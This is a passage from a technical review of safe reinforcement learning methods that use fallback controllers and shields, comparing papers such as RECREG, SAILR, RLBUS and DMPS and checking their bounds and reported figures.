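The model must be calibrated, meaning that its errors are about as large as its stated uncertainty. The theorem requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the real next state differs from the prediction by no more than $\beta$ times the model's uncertainty, for some positive $\beta$. But the radius of the ellipsoid does not depend on $\beta$. If errors of six standard deviations are possible, a large enough $\beta$ satisfies the condition, but an ellipsoid with a radius of 3.82 can fail to contain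 the real state. The figure of 0.98 also does not account for $\delta$, the probability that the model is not calibrated.

Early in training, the program has to estimate $\alpha$, $\ell$ and the noise from few examples. If it overestimates the length scale $\ell$, the model has too little uncertainty about states it has no data on. If it underestimates $\alpha$, the model predicts with too little uncertainty that an unfamiliar action will hardly change the state. In both cases the ellipsoids are too small.

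The distributions must also stay close to Gaussian. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this by drawing 5,000 samples at each predicted step and measuring their skewness and tail weight. Most cart-pole steps passed. In the obstacle tasks, steps 12 to 20 all failed, mainly because of skewness.

These tests could not have settled the question anyway. The rule depends on outcomes that occur about once in 10,000 attempts, and a set of 5,000 samples has only about a 40% chance of including one. The samples also came from the learned model, so the tests compare two calculations with the same model and cannot detect its errors.

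Finally, the fallback must keep the system in the safe set, and the road task raises doubts about whether it does. The paper includes every speed up to the limit of 0.01 in the safe set. According to its printed figures, the linear fallback reduces a speed of 0.01 by only 0.00014 per step, while a disturbance can increase it by 0.001. Full braking would reduce it by 0.002, enough to offset the disturbance, but the linear controller does not brake fully at that speed. The trained agents still obeyed the limit, so the printed figures may be wrong, or the random disturbances may have mostly cancelled out.

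### Is the ellipsoid large enough?

The following check is the present author's own calculation and not part of the paper. Goodall and Belardinelli choose $z$ from the normal distribution of a single variable and conclude that the ellipsoid contains the state with a probability of at least 0.9999. With several variables, an ellipsoid of the same radius contains less of the probability, because the state can deviate in more directions. The squared radius that is needed follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are state variables:

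| State variables | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability outside a radius of 3.82 | 0.013% | 0.068% | 0.56% | 20% |
| Radius that leaves 0.01% outside | 3.89 | 4.29 | 4.85 | 6.11 |

For the cart-pole, which has four variables, the state is therefore outside the ellipsoid 0.56% of the time instead of the intended 0.01%. For the hopping robot, which has 11, it is outside one time in five.

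The risk of failure is lower than these figures, because a state outside the ellipsoid can still be permitted. For a single straight limit, only the deviation towards that limit matters, so the one-dimensional value applies. If the ellipsoid just touches the limit, the probability that the state crosses the limit is about 0.007%.

But the cart-pole has four such limits, two for the cart's position and two for the pole's angle, and the rule applies the same radius at every predicted step. The risk budget from the previous section requires $\epsilon_t$ to cover the whole recovery. Adding up the risks for four limits over 20 steps gives a bound of about 0.5% per decision, not counting the risk of missing the safe set at the end. Over 200 decisions, the bound on the total risk exceeds 1, so it provides no guarantee.

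The actual risk is probably much lower, since most predicted paths stay well away from the limits, but the bound of 0.98 does not follow from a radius of 3.82. Increasing the radius to about 5.5 would fix this part of the argument for four variables and 20 steps, if the distributions are Gaussian and the model is right. The ellipsoids would then be 43% wider, so the fallback would intervene more often.

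(The paper contains a related slip. It gives $\epsilon_t = 10^{-5}$ for its experiments and puts the number of samples that a sampling method would need at 46,000. At 99% confidence, $10^{-5}$ actually requires about 460,000. Both the figure of 46,000 and the bound of 0.98 over 200 steps fit $10^{-4}$.)

### Training an additional backup policy

If the designer has a good model but a weak fallback, learning how to reach the safe set helps more than learning the dynamics. RLBUS (Rabiee and Safari, 2025, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*) starts with several hand-designed backup policies, each with its own small safe set, and trains a neural network as an additional backup policy.

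Close to a safe set, the network gives way to the hand-designed policy. Let $g_S(x)$ be positive inside the safe set and negative outside, and let $u_S(x)$ be the hand-designed policy for this set. If $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the network's output, the additional policy is

$$u_\theta(x) = \xi\, u_S(x) + (1-\xi)\,\pi_\theta(x)$$

where $\xi$ depends on $g_S(x)$. It is 1 inside the safe set and falls smoothly to 0 in a narrow band around it. Inside the safe set, only the hand-designed policy acts, so the set remains safe whatever the network has learned. The transition is smooth because the method uses a backup control barrier function, which needs derivatives of the simulated paths. The bands around different safe sets must not overlap, or it would be unclear which hand-designed policy should take over.

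For every backup policy $j$, the program simulates the path from the current state and calculates a margin $h_j(x)$, which is negative if the path violates a constraint or does not end in a safe set. The margin of the state is the largest of these:

$$h(x) = \max_j h_j(x)$$

A state is therefore recoverable if at least one of the policies can recover from it. If a hand-designed policy has a margin of 0.3 and the untrained network has a margin of $-2$, the combined margin is 0.3. The network can add recoverable states but cannot remove any that the hand-designed policies already provide, so safety does not depend on how well the training goes.

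In practice, the program replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations that never exceed the true values. It also checks the path only at intervals, so it has to keep a reserve in the margin. If the checks are $T_s$ seconds apart and the margin can change by at most $L$ per second, a reserve of $\tfrac{1}{2}T_sL$ is enough, because every moment is within half an interval of a check. For example, if $T_s = 0.1$ and $L = 2$, the reserve is 0.1.

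The simulated paths also provide the training data. Every state and action along a path receives the path's margin as its reward, so the network learns to follow paths that stay far from the constraints. The paths of the hand-designed policies go into the same data set, since the program has to simulate them anyway. The network changes only between episodes. Rabiee and Safari train the task policy at the same time, and the states it visits determine where the backup policy is trained. The recoverable region therefore tends to grow toward the states required for the task.

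RLBUS was tested on an inverted pendulum, with one hand-designed policy for the upright position and one for the horizontal position. The task rewarded the agent for holding the pendulum at 0.8 radians from upright, which was outside both policies' recoverable regions. A task policy without protection violated the constraints several times during training. With the two hand-designed policies there were no violations, but the agent could not reach its target. With the additional network there were also no violations, and after 100 episodes the recoverable region included the target and the agent earned more reward than with the hand-designed policies alone.

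The pendulum has only two state variables, and Rabiee and Safari plot the region's growth without quantifying it. A designer could also have solved the problem more simply by adding a third linear controller at 0.8 radians, since holding the pendulum there takes less than half of the available torque. Learning is more useful when nobody knows in advance where an additional controller would help.

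Rabiee and Safari call the training algorithm model-free, but the method as a whole needs the exact dynamics to simulate the paths and calculate the margins. Without the exact dynamics, the theorem would no longer guarantee that there are no violations.

### A policy rewarded for arriving

Yun and colleagues train their approach policy before the task policy, in a separate phase, and then keep it fixed. Their certified part is a linear controller with a small ellipsoid around an equilibrium. The reward is as simple as possible. The policy receives 1 when it first reaches the ellipsoid and nothing before that, and the episode ends on arrival or on failure. With a discount factor $\beta$ and deterministic dynamics, the value of a state is

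$$V(x) = \begin{cases}\beta^{N} & \text{if the policy safely reaches the safe set after } N \text{ steps} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A policy that crashes and a policy that hovers forever without arriving both get zero. This is harmless for a fallback because the switching test rejects both.

Discounting also helps here, although it can produce the wrong policy when the objective is to minimise a failure cost. With $\beta = 0.99$, arriving after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and after 100 steps 0.37, so the best policy takes the fastest safe path from every state. No other policy can recover from more states within the recovery horizon, however long that horizon is. A trained network only approximates the best policy, so its recoverable region may be smaller.

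Yun and colleagues compared the learned policy with a hand-designed one that leads into the same certified set. Both were part of a backup control barrier function that corrected the task policy's actions:

| | Vehicle in a lane | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 3 | 10 |
| Recoverable share of tested states, hand-designed | 23% | 60% |
| Recoverable share of tested states, learned | 33% | 84% |
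| Position error, hand-designed | 0.97 m | 1.34 m |
| Position error, learned | 0.53 m | 0.59 m |

For the vehicle, they tested a grid of nearly five million states. The vehicle had to follow a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but the lane allows only 1.8 metres. Even a perfect driver who stays in the lane would have a root-mean-square error (the measure used in the table) of about 0.35 metres. The learned policy removed about 70% of the error above that minimum.

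No policy can recover from some of the tested states, so the share of 33% understates how close the policy came to the best possible result. In a separate test with a longer horizon, the learned policy's recoverable region covered 98% of the largest possible one. Yun and colleagues calculated that largest region with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a cross-section at 5 m/s.

The quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 metres, under a ceiling at 3 metres. The tests covered states relevant to this task, and the largest improvement was near the ceiling, where the share of recoverable states rose from 35.5% to 69.3%. A quadrotor upside down at the top of a loop has to turn over before its thrust can push it upwards, and a controller designed for hovering handles this badly.

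With either approach policy, there were no violations in 10,000 test episodes per task, spread over ten training runs. MPS, which has a similar theoretical guarantee, left the lane in 2.2% of episodes, by as much as 0.67 metres. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the controllers making decisions only at fixed intervals during the test. So even with a known model, the implemented controller may not meet the conditions of the proof.

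The approach policy took 14 minutes to train for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor, on one graphics processor. The quadrotor's controller takes 0.62 milliseconds per decision. Adding two walls to the quadrotor's ceiling required a new certified set and new training, after which there were again no violations.

These results all come from simulations with deterministic dynamics that the designer knew exactly. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics and hardware tests as future work. The method can work without written equations if the designer has a simulator that supplies derivatives, but the simulator has to be accurate.

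### Learning both at once

The methods for learning the dynamics and learning the approach policy are hard to combine, although an agent that learned both would seem to need the least prior knowledge. The Gaussian process calculation has a closed form because the fallback is linear. Goodall and Belardinelli note that more complicated policies would require sampling, which their method was meant to avoid. A designer could still simulate a neural fallback in the learned model, but that would require the large number of simulations described in the previous section.

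## Training the task policy while the fallback intervenes

The methods so far keep a system safe whatever the task policy proposes, but they do not specify what the task policy should learn from an intervention. During an intervention, the agent proposes one action, the fallback executes another, and a reward and a next state follow. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes the proposed and executed actions are the same, so the designer has to decide which one to credit for the outcome.

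### Four ways to record an intervention

Suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. The task policy proposes holding the speed, and the fallback brakes instead. The car earns a reward of 0.5 for this step and reaches a state with an estimated value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, what actually happened is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5$. Before the step, the agent's Q-function gave holding a value of 8 and braking a value of 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the four main ways to record the step have these effects:

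| What the agent records | Hold, after one update | Brake, after one update | Hold, in the long run | Brake, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action, with what followed | 6.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| The executed action, with what followed | 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| A penalty of 1 for the proposal, and the end of the episode | 3.5 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Zero for the proposal, and the executed action as usual | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

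The long-run values assume that the same intervention keeps recurring and that the next state's value stays at 5.

Recovery RL records the proposed action and so treats the fallback as part of the environment. The resulting estimate for holding the speed is correct, since proposing it leads to braking. But the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. If the agent proposes braking instead, the estimate for braking also rises to 5, and the two proposals are then equally good. The records also go out of date if the fallback is still learning, because they reflect the effects of an earlier version.

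Goodall and Belardinelli object that a fallback's switching rule makes mistakes early in training. It can allow a dangerous action with a high reward, and the task policy may then get stuck proposing that action. They argue that treating interventions as part of the environment does not solve this. In the example, it solves only half the problem, because the inflated estimate falls from 8 to 5 but no further.

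Recording the executed action gives data that remain true even if the fallback changes. However, the estimate for holding never changes, because the system never holds in this state. The error also spreads to earlier states. Q-learning values a state by its best action, so a state one step earlier gets $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$ from this one instead of $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. The agent therefore seeks out states where the fallback will override it. Recording the executed action also causes a problem for algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from actions that the current policy chose, because the fallback chose this action instead.

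The two remaining methods both discourage the proposal, but they depend on the sign of the rewards.

### A value of zero for rejected actions

Goodall and Belardinelli use the last method in the table for *RECREG*. They define a safety-aware Bellman operator, which gives the target for each update:

$$(B_{\text{safe}}Q)(s,a) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if the switching rule accepts } a \text{ in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

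Repeated updates provably converge to the Q-function of the best policy that uses only actions the fallback accepts. While the fallback is still learning, the updates use the set of actions it currently accepts, and the target stabilizes as the fallback does.

The proof requires rewards that are never negative. Suppose each step costs 1 until the car reaches its goal, and the best accepted route takes five steps. With a discount of 0.9, that route is worth $-4.1$. A rejected action is worth 0, so the agent prefers it. Adding a constant to every reward removes the negative values, but in a task that ends at the goal, it also pays the agent for arriving late. A safer remedy is to give rejected actions a value below any possible return, which here means below $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$. (One of the paper's own test tasks, MediaStreaming, has an average return of about $-21$, so the theorem does not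 cover it unless the researchers shifted its rewards for training.)

The value of zero can also be too low. For the robot at the edge of the table, a threshold of 10% rules out both going back and waiting, so the operator assigns the state a value of zero. But the fallback would bring the robot back with a probability of 87.5%, and the robot could then continue earning rewards. The task policy therefore learns to avoid such states more than their risk justifies.

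### SAILR: ending the agent's episode

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that penalises interventions and is meant to produce a task policy that no longer needs the fallback after training. This matters if the fallback depends on something available only during training, such as a large computer that plans at every step.

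SAILR's switching rule compares the risk of the proposed action with the risk of letting the fallback act at once. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the safety critic's estimate for taking action $a$ and then following the fallback $\mu$, and let $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ be its estimate for following the fallback immediately. The fallback takes over if

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

The difference on the left is the action's advantage, which here measures added risk. For the robot at the edge, waiting once before going back adds 4.4 percentage points to the risk. With $\eta=0.01$, the rule rejects waiting and accepts going back. In a state where the fallback would fail 60% of the time, the rule still accepts any action that is no worse than the fallback. If failure is certain whatever the agent does, the rule accepts every action. Wagener and colleagues consider this better than a fixed limit on risk,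 because the fallback is useless in such a state and the agent may as well explore.

With $\eta=0$ and an exact critic, the combined system is at least as safe as the fallback alone. Otherwise, each accepted action can increase the risk by as much as $\eta$, and the total increase is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 per action gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative, and limiting the added risk to 1% requires $\eta=0.0001$. These risks are also discounted, so they understate late failures.

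When the rule intervenes, the fallback steers the real system to safety, but the agent's record of the episode ends there with a reward of $-1$. The agent therefore trains on an ordinary unconstrained problem in which some actions end the episode. Any standard algorithm can solve this problem, and unlike Lagrangian relaxation, it doesn't require adjusting a penalty weight during training.

The best policy for this problem never triggers an intervention. SAILR assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so a policy that always proposes accepted actions earns at least 0 from any point on, which is better than the $-1$ for an intervention. This reasoning assumes that every state has an accepted action. The advantage rule provides one, because the action with the lowest estimated risk cannot be riskier than the fallback. With a rule that rejects every action in some states, the agent might collect rewards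 on the way into such a state and then accept the penalty. If rewards could be negative, ending the episode for a single penalty of 1 could be the best option, so SAILR depends on the sign of the rewards, as *RECREG* does.

Suppose training finds a policy $\hat\pi$ whose return in this problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for running $\hat\pi$ without the fallback:

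$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon, \qquad \bar V^{\hat\pi} \le \bar Q_0 + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

The first is about reward, where $\pi^*$ is any comparison policy and $P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that it would trigger the rule. The second is about the discounted risk of failure $\bar V$. It takes the fallback's estimated initial risk, $\bar Q_0$, and adds a term for the tolerance $\eta$ and for $\sigma$, which measures how much the critic may underestimate the risk.

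With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. If the comparison policy has a 1% probability of triggering the rule, the loss of return is at most $2+\varepsilon$. If the probability is 50%, the bound is at least 100 and guarantees nothing. The second bound, on the added risk, is more demanding. Even if the policy comes within 1 point of the best return ($\varepsilon=1$), this bound is at least 1. To guarantee an added risk of at most 1%, training has to come within 0.01 of the best return. In the more general version of the theorem, the risk term is $\varepsilon$ divided by the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 100 would reduce it to 1% for $\varepsilon=1$. However, such a large penalty may make the problem harder to learn.

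The experiments used two simulated robots. A point robot earned reward for following a circle at high speed but had to stay within a region smaller than the circle, and its fallback slowed it down. A half-cheetah earned reward for running forward but had to keep one of its links within a range of heights, and its fallback was a reset. During training, SAILR had far fewer violations than three methods based on constrained optimisation, and orders of magnitude fewer on the half-cheetah. After training, SAILR did about as well on the half-cheetah as CPO, one of those three methods.

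In one version of the half-cheetah experiment, the rule predicted the link's height only one step ahead. There were no violations during training, but the task policy was consistently unsafe once it ran without the fallback. The absence of violations during training can therefore be due entirely to the fallback. Wagener and colleagues think that this rule probably left some states without any accepted action. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without the fallback.

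### Does intervention lower the final performance?

SAILR's first bound suggests that intervention reduces task performance by an amount that depends on how often the best policy would trigger it. Oh and colleagues argue that this loss is avoidable, and prove that it is zero for a perfect filter. Such a filter replaces an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever, and the replacement keeps the system in that set.

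The best safe policy proposes only actions that keep the system in the largest set, so the filter never alters them and the policy achieves the same return with or without it. Any policy that runs through the filter executes only safe actions, so its return cannot exceed that of the best safe policy. The best return is therefore the same in both problems. Training also converges as usual, because the environment combined with a fixed filter is also a Markov decision process.

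This is consistent with SAILR's bound. If the comparison policy $\pi^*$ is the best safe policy, a perfect filter never intervenes on it, so $P(\pi^*)$ is zero.

Oh and colleagues record the proposed action, as in Recovery RL, and keep the filter in place after training. Their theorem holds even if the agent goes on proposing dangerous actions, since the filter replaces them without lowering the best achievable return. However, the filter must not change over time, which excludes a fallback that learns alongside the agent. The theorem also applies only to the end result of training and does not bound how long training takes.

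Experiments tested the idea on a simulated car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with two independently driven wheels and more than 40 observed variables. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside such a wall. Both filters used a fallback learned by reinforcement learning. One filter used a learned value to check whether an action was safe. The other simulated the action and the fallback until the car came to a stop, which is a known safe state.

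The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task, each with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. The filter with the learned value allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. SAC's episodes ended at a violation in these experiments. The final returns were at least as high as those of CPO and SAC. On Circle, training with the simulating filter converged faster and to a clearly higher return, probably because the filter prevented many useless attempts to drive through the wall.

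A filter cannot raise the best achievable return, so the advantage on Circle must come from how the agents trained. The experiment shows that an imperfect filter can be good enough when the system can stop safely almost anywhere. It does not test the theorem's main condition, because nobody computed the largest safe set for this car, and the learned fallback may be far from perfect.

The theorem does not cover most of the fallbacks in the earlier sections. If a fallback brakes only gently, for example, the filter blocks actions after which harder braking could still save the car. By the same reasoning as above, training converges at best to the highest return among policies that stay within the states from which the fallback can recover. This can still be the overall optimum, as in a task that only requires balancing a pole upright. But for the one-legged robot whose fallback could only keep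 it standing, the highest return under the filter was the return for standing still.

### Safe, but in the way

The fallback may keep the agent from taking a good route even if it could recover from every state along it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues) describes a test in which a robot has to reach a goal inside two concentric, rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. With model predictive shielding (MPS), the robot approaches the first opening, the fallback pushes it away from the wall, and it approaches again. In most runs, the robot still could not get past the first wall at the end of training. In many of the paper's tests, the number of interventions rose during training because the agent explored less and headed more directly for the goal.

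Another problem is rapid switching between the task policy and the fallback, often called chattering. Suppose a car has a speed limit of 20 m/s, a task policy that always accelerates at 2 m/s², and a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s². With half-second time steps, the car accelerates until its next step would exceed the limit, slows by 2.5 m/s, and accelerates again. The fallback intervenes in two out of seven steps, and the car averages 18.5 m/s. Holding 20 m/s would be faster and smoother. Oh and colleagues cite reports of such oscillations with task policies that do not take the filter into account. Training with the filter in place can prevent them if speed earns reward, because the agent then learns that proposing more acceleration at the limit makes the car slower.

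An agent that has learned from its proposed actions may still rely on the fallback to brake before every wall. If it does, the car will hit the first wall it reaches after an operator removes the fallback.

### Planning a recovery that serves the task

Banerjee and colleagues use recovery regret to measure how much a fallback harms task performance. Recovery regret is an average over the states visited. In a state where the fallback acts, the regret is the difference between the best achievable return and the return from taking the fallback's action once and behaving optimally afterwards. In all other states it is zero. For example, if the fallback acts in 10% of the states visited and lowers the best achievable return by 3 points each time, the recovery regret is 0.3.

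Their method, dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS), keeps the switching rule of MPS but changes what happens after a rejection. A planner searches for the sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

subject to the condition that the original fallback could recover from every state along the way. The sum covers the rewards within the planning horizon of $n$ steps, and the task policy's own Q-function estimates what comes after. The system executes the first action of the plan and then repeats the whole procedure. If the planner finds nothing, the original fallback acts, so safety does not depend on the planner. Where the fallback would simply stop the robot in front of an obstacle, the planner can steer around it.

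When DMPS replaces a proposed action with a planned one, the task policy learns from both. DMPS records a large penalty for the rejected proposal and the actual outcome for the planned action. The agent learns what not to propose and also gets an example of a better action, whereas plain MPS mostly gives it examples of retreating.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the recovery regret shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$ if the planner has unlimited time to search. This result is weak for a short horizon $n$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $n=5$, the factor is 0.95, and halving the bound takes 69 steps. The bound is also proportional to the largest error of the Q-function, so most of the improvement has to come from a better Q-function. The proof compares the plan with the best possible path and seems to assume that the fallback could recover from every state on that path. If it could not, the planner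 is not allowed to take that path. A car at a level crossing that is too wide for MPS would therefore stay stuck with DMPS too, while gatekeeper's later switch would let it cross.

They compared DMPS with MPS on five tasks in fixed surroundings and eight with moving obstacles or walls, with five training runs each and a horizon of five steps. The differences were largest in the eight moving tasks. Half of them used a robot that can accelerate in any direction, and the others a robot with two driven wheels:

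| Task | Interventions per episode, DMPS | Interventions per episode, MPS | Return, DMPS | Return, MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, any direction | 9.3 | 144.1 | 13.2 | −1.3 |
| One rotating wall, any direction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls, any direction | 4.5 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| Two thick rotating walls, any direction | 24.2 | 239.8 | 13.0 | −0.9 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 105.2 | 144.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
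| One rotating wall, two wheels | 3.1 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Two rotating walls, two wheels | 5.5 | 52.5 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Two thick rotating walls, two wheels | 18.4 | 106.2 | 13.0 | 8.5 |

On average, DMPS intervened about 21 times per episode, 76% fewer than MPS, which intervened about 90 times. (The paper's text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1, which do not match its table.) With a single wall, planning made little difference because the fallback rarely blocked the robot for long. With moving obstacles and a two-wheeled robot, the agent still needed more than 100 interventions per episode after training, so planning did not always remove the dependence on the shield.

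Three methods without a shield, including CPO, had negative returns in all eight tasks. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the harsh penalties for violations taught these agents to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. Any method that relies on penalties runs this risk, although in DMPS the planner still provides the agent with safe ways forward.

The planner's performance also depends on how far training has progressed. Early on, the Q-function was poor, and some robots passed the first wall but got stuck before the second. With a better Q-function, the planner chose better actions, which gave the agent better data. Shorter and longer horizons led to the same final performance in one task, but looking only one step ahead did not work.

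DMPS needs an exact, deterministic model. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, which would be too slow for a robot that has to decide ten times a second. The researchers expect a faster programming language and parallel computation to reduce this time.

### One policy for both purposes

If a single policy serves as both the task policy and the fallback, the question of credit disappears because the system always executes that policy's own action. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) train such a policy to maximise reward where it can already stay safe and minimise danger everywhere else.

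The policy's feasible region $X$ is the set of states from which it would never violate a constraint. To find this region, the algorithm computes a feasibility function, for example $F(x) = \gamma^{N(x)}$, where $N(x)$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma=0.9$, a violation in four steps gives 0.66, one in ten steps gives 0.35, and no violation gives 0. If $f(x,u)$ is the next state and $V$ the current policy's return, the new policy chooses

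$$u = \begin{cases} \arg\max_u\ r(x,u) + \gamma V(f(x,u)) \ \text{ with } f(x,u)\in X & \text{if } x \in X \\ \arg\min_u\ F(f(x,u)) & \text{if } x \notin X\end{cases}$$

The algorithm then computes the new policy's return and feasible region, and repeats the update.

For example, a car's first policy might always brake gently, at 2.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, its feasible region then starts 80 metres from the wall. Farther away, the update lets the car drive faster, as long as its next state is also in the region. Closer to the wall, the update shifts the policy towards harder braking because that delays the collision. Harder braking avoids the collision altogether from some of these states, so the region expands and its boundary moves towards the limit of 40 metres. The policy can then earn reward in more states.

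Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks from one update to the next, that the return within it never falls, and that both converge to the best possible values. Lagrangian methods lack these guarantees for the policies they produce during training, and often oscillate between being too cautious and too risky.

These proofs assume a finite number of states and known, deterministic dynamics. The algorithm computes an improved policy but does not protect a machine while an untrained agent explores on it. The policy's feasible region may even be empty at the start. Yang and colleagues report no violations on low-dimensional tasks, but only fewer violations than with existing methods on high-dimensional ones.

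Using a single policy also gives up the main practical advantage of a separate, fixed fallback, which is that an engineer has to verify it only once. A single policy changes with every update, so the engineer has to establish its feasible region again each time, and a mistake in an update can affect safe behaviour as well as task performance.

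## Choosing a design and testing it

A designer choosing a fallback needs to know how much each additional piece of knowledge about the dynamics helps. RECREG allows a fairly direct comparison, because Goodall and Belardinelli run the same scheme in three modes with different amounts of this knowledge. In every mode, the fallback minimises the probability of ever breaking a safety rule, and the task policy keeps control as long as the fallback could still hold the remaining risk below a threshold. The modes differ in how the program obtains that risk.

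### One scheme at three levels of knowledge

In the exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities. The program calculates the fallback and the risk of every action before training starts, so the guarantee holds from the first step. The agent only has to learn the rewards.

In the model-based mode, the program estimates transition probabilities from how often each next state has followed each state and action. It then calculates the risk over the next $H$ steps and accepts an action only if the estimated risk is at least $\epsilon'$ below the threshold. The guarantee applies once the agent has tried every action in every state on the order of $N = (H/\epsilon')^2\,|S|\log(|A||S|/\delta)$ times.

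In MediaStreaming, one of the test tasks, the agent manages a data buffer with 20 fill levels. It can fill the buffer fast or slowly and must never let it run empty. The settings for this task are $H=5$, $\epsilon'=0.0005$ and $\delta=0.0001$, which gives

$$N = 10{,}000^2 \times 20 \times \log(400{,}000) \approx 2.6 \times 10^{10}$$

There are 40 state-action pairs, and the program runs at about 1,300 steps per second in this mode, so visiting the pairs equally often would still take 25 years. The formula leaves out a constant factor, and a more explicit bound in the proof gives about five billion visits per pair, which would take five years. A larger $\epsilon'$ would reduce the required number of visits quadratically, but $\epsilon'$ has to stay below the threshold for a single step, which is only 0.001 if 40 steps share a total risk of 0.04.

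The guarantee doesn't apply while the agent is collecting these visits, which include trying every dangerous action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using data from earlier operation or a simulator. The method calculates a range for each transition probability from these data and plans for the worst values in the ranges. With little data the ranges are wide, so the agent has less freedom but is still safe with the stated confidence. If the data are so scarce that even the best policy's worst-case risk at the start exceeds the limit, the method cannot provide a shield. In the paper's experiments, the return rose with the number of samples. Existing shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact could violate the safety limit.

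In RECREG's model-free mode, the agent learns the fallback with eventual discounting and estimates its risk with the finite-horizon update. The guarantee holds only in the limit, and only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A working switching rule prevents the agent from trying dangerous actions that often. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect a machine during training, and the agent may never meet its conditions.

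### What the tabular tests found

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on nine tasks with 20 to 8,124 states, not counting the memory that some safety rules require. They trained with ten random seeds per task and averaged the results over the last 100 episodes. The table gives the return for four tasks, with the share of safe episodes in brackets. Its last column shows ProbShield, which is also given the transition probabilities.

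| Task and safety target | Exact | Model-based | Model-free | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming, 0.96 | −21.4 (0.951) | −22.9 (0.985) | −21.7 (0.961) | −26.0 (0.990) |
| BridgeCrossing, 0.95 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.997 (0.998) | 0.998 (0.998) | 0.933 (0.978) |
| ColourBombV2, 0.99 | 26.3 (0.997) | 23.2 (0.996) | 26.5 (0.979) | 19.0 (0.985) |
| MiniPacman, 0.99 | 0.995 (0.997) | 0.063 (0.984) | 0.912 (0.894) | 0.966 (0.993) |

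Knowing the transition probabilities made little difference on the small tasks but a large difference on MiniPacman, where the agent has to collect food without meeting a ghost. In the exact mode, the agent nearly always got the food and stayed safe. In the model-based mode, it stayed fairly safe but hardly ever got the food, and in the model-free mode, the ghost caught it in about one episode in ten. None of the nine methods without the transition probabilities reached the target of 0.99.

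The model-based and model-free modes each reached the target in five of the nine tasks, although some of the misses are within the margin of error. These counts use a target of 0.99 for ColourBombV2, as given in the results, but the task description gives 0.975. With 0.975, the model-free mode reached the target in eight tasks and the model-based mode in six.

The theorem cannot explain the safety of the model-based results, because it would have required billions of visits. The check also used far fewer simulated paths than the proof requires. The settings list 8,124 per decision, compared with about 79 million needed for the stated error and confidence.

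### ProbShield and the risk budget

The two methods that are given the probabilities differ in how they allocate the total acceptable risk. Suppose a robot must cross a corridor of five cells beside a lava pit. Its move from each cell has a 1% chance of ending in the lava, so the total risk of crossing is 4.9%, and the limit is 5%.

RECREG's theorem divides the limit into thresholds, and each threshold has to cover both the proposed move and the fallback's whole retreat. Entering the first cell requires a threshold of 1%, because the robot might have to back out. Moving on from the first cell requires about 3%, and from the second about 4%. From the middle cell, the fallback itself would continue to the far end. The thresholds therefore have to add up to about 8%. With a limit of 5%, the robot cannot cross, even though crossing is safe enough.

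To avoid counting the retreat several times, Goodall and Belardinelli subtract only the risk of failing at the very next step. This lets the robot cross, but the thresholds can then add up to more than the limit, so the theorem no longer applies. Suppose each step on an icy slope has a 1% chance of starting an unstoppable slide that ends in the lava three steps later, while standing still carries no risk. No step on the ice causes an immediate failure, so the budget stays at 5% and the rule keeps accepting steps. After 100 steps, the probability that the robot has started to slide is 63%.

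*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* solves both problems by adding the remaining risk $q$ to the state. Along with each action, the agent chooses how much risk $\alpha(s')$ it may still take in every possible next state $s'$. If it always picks a single action $a$ (it may also randomise), the choice has to satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q, \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

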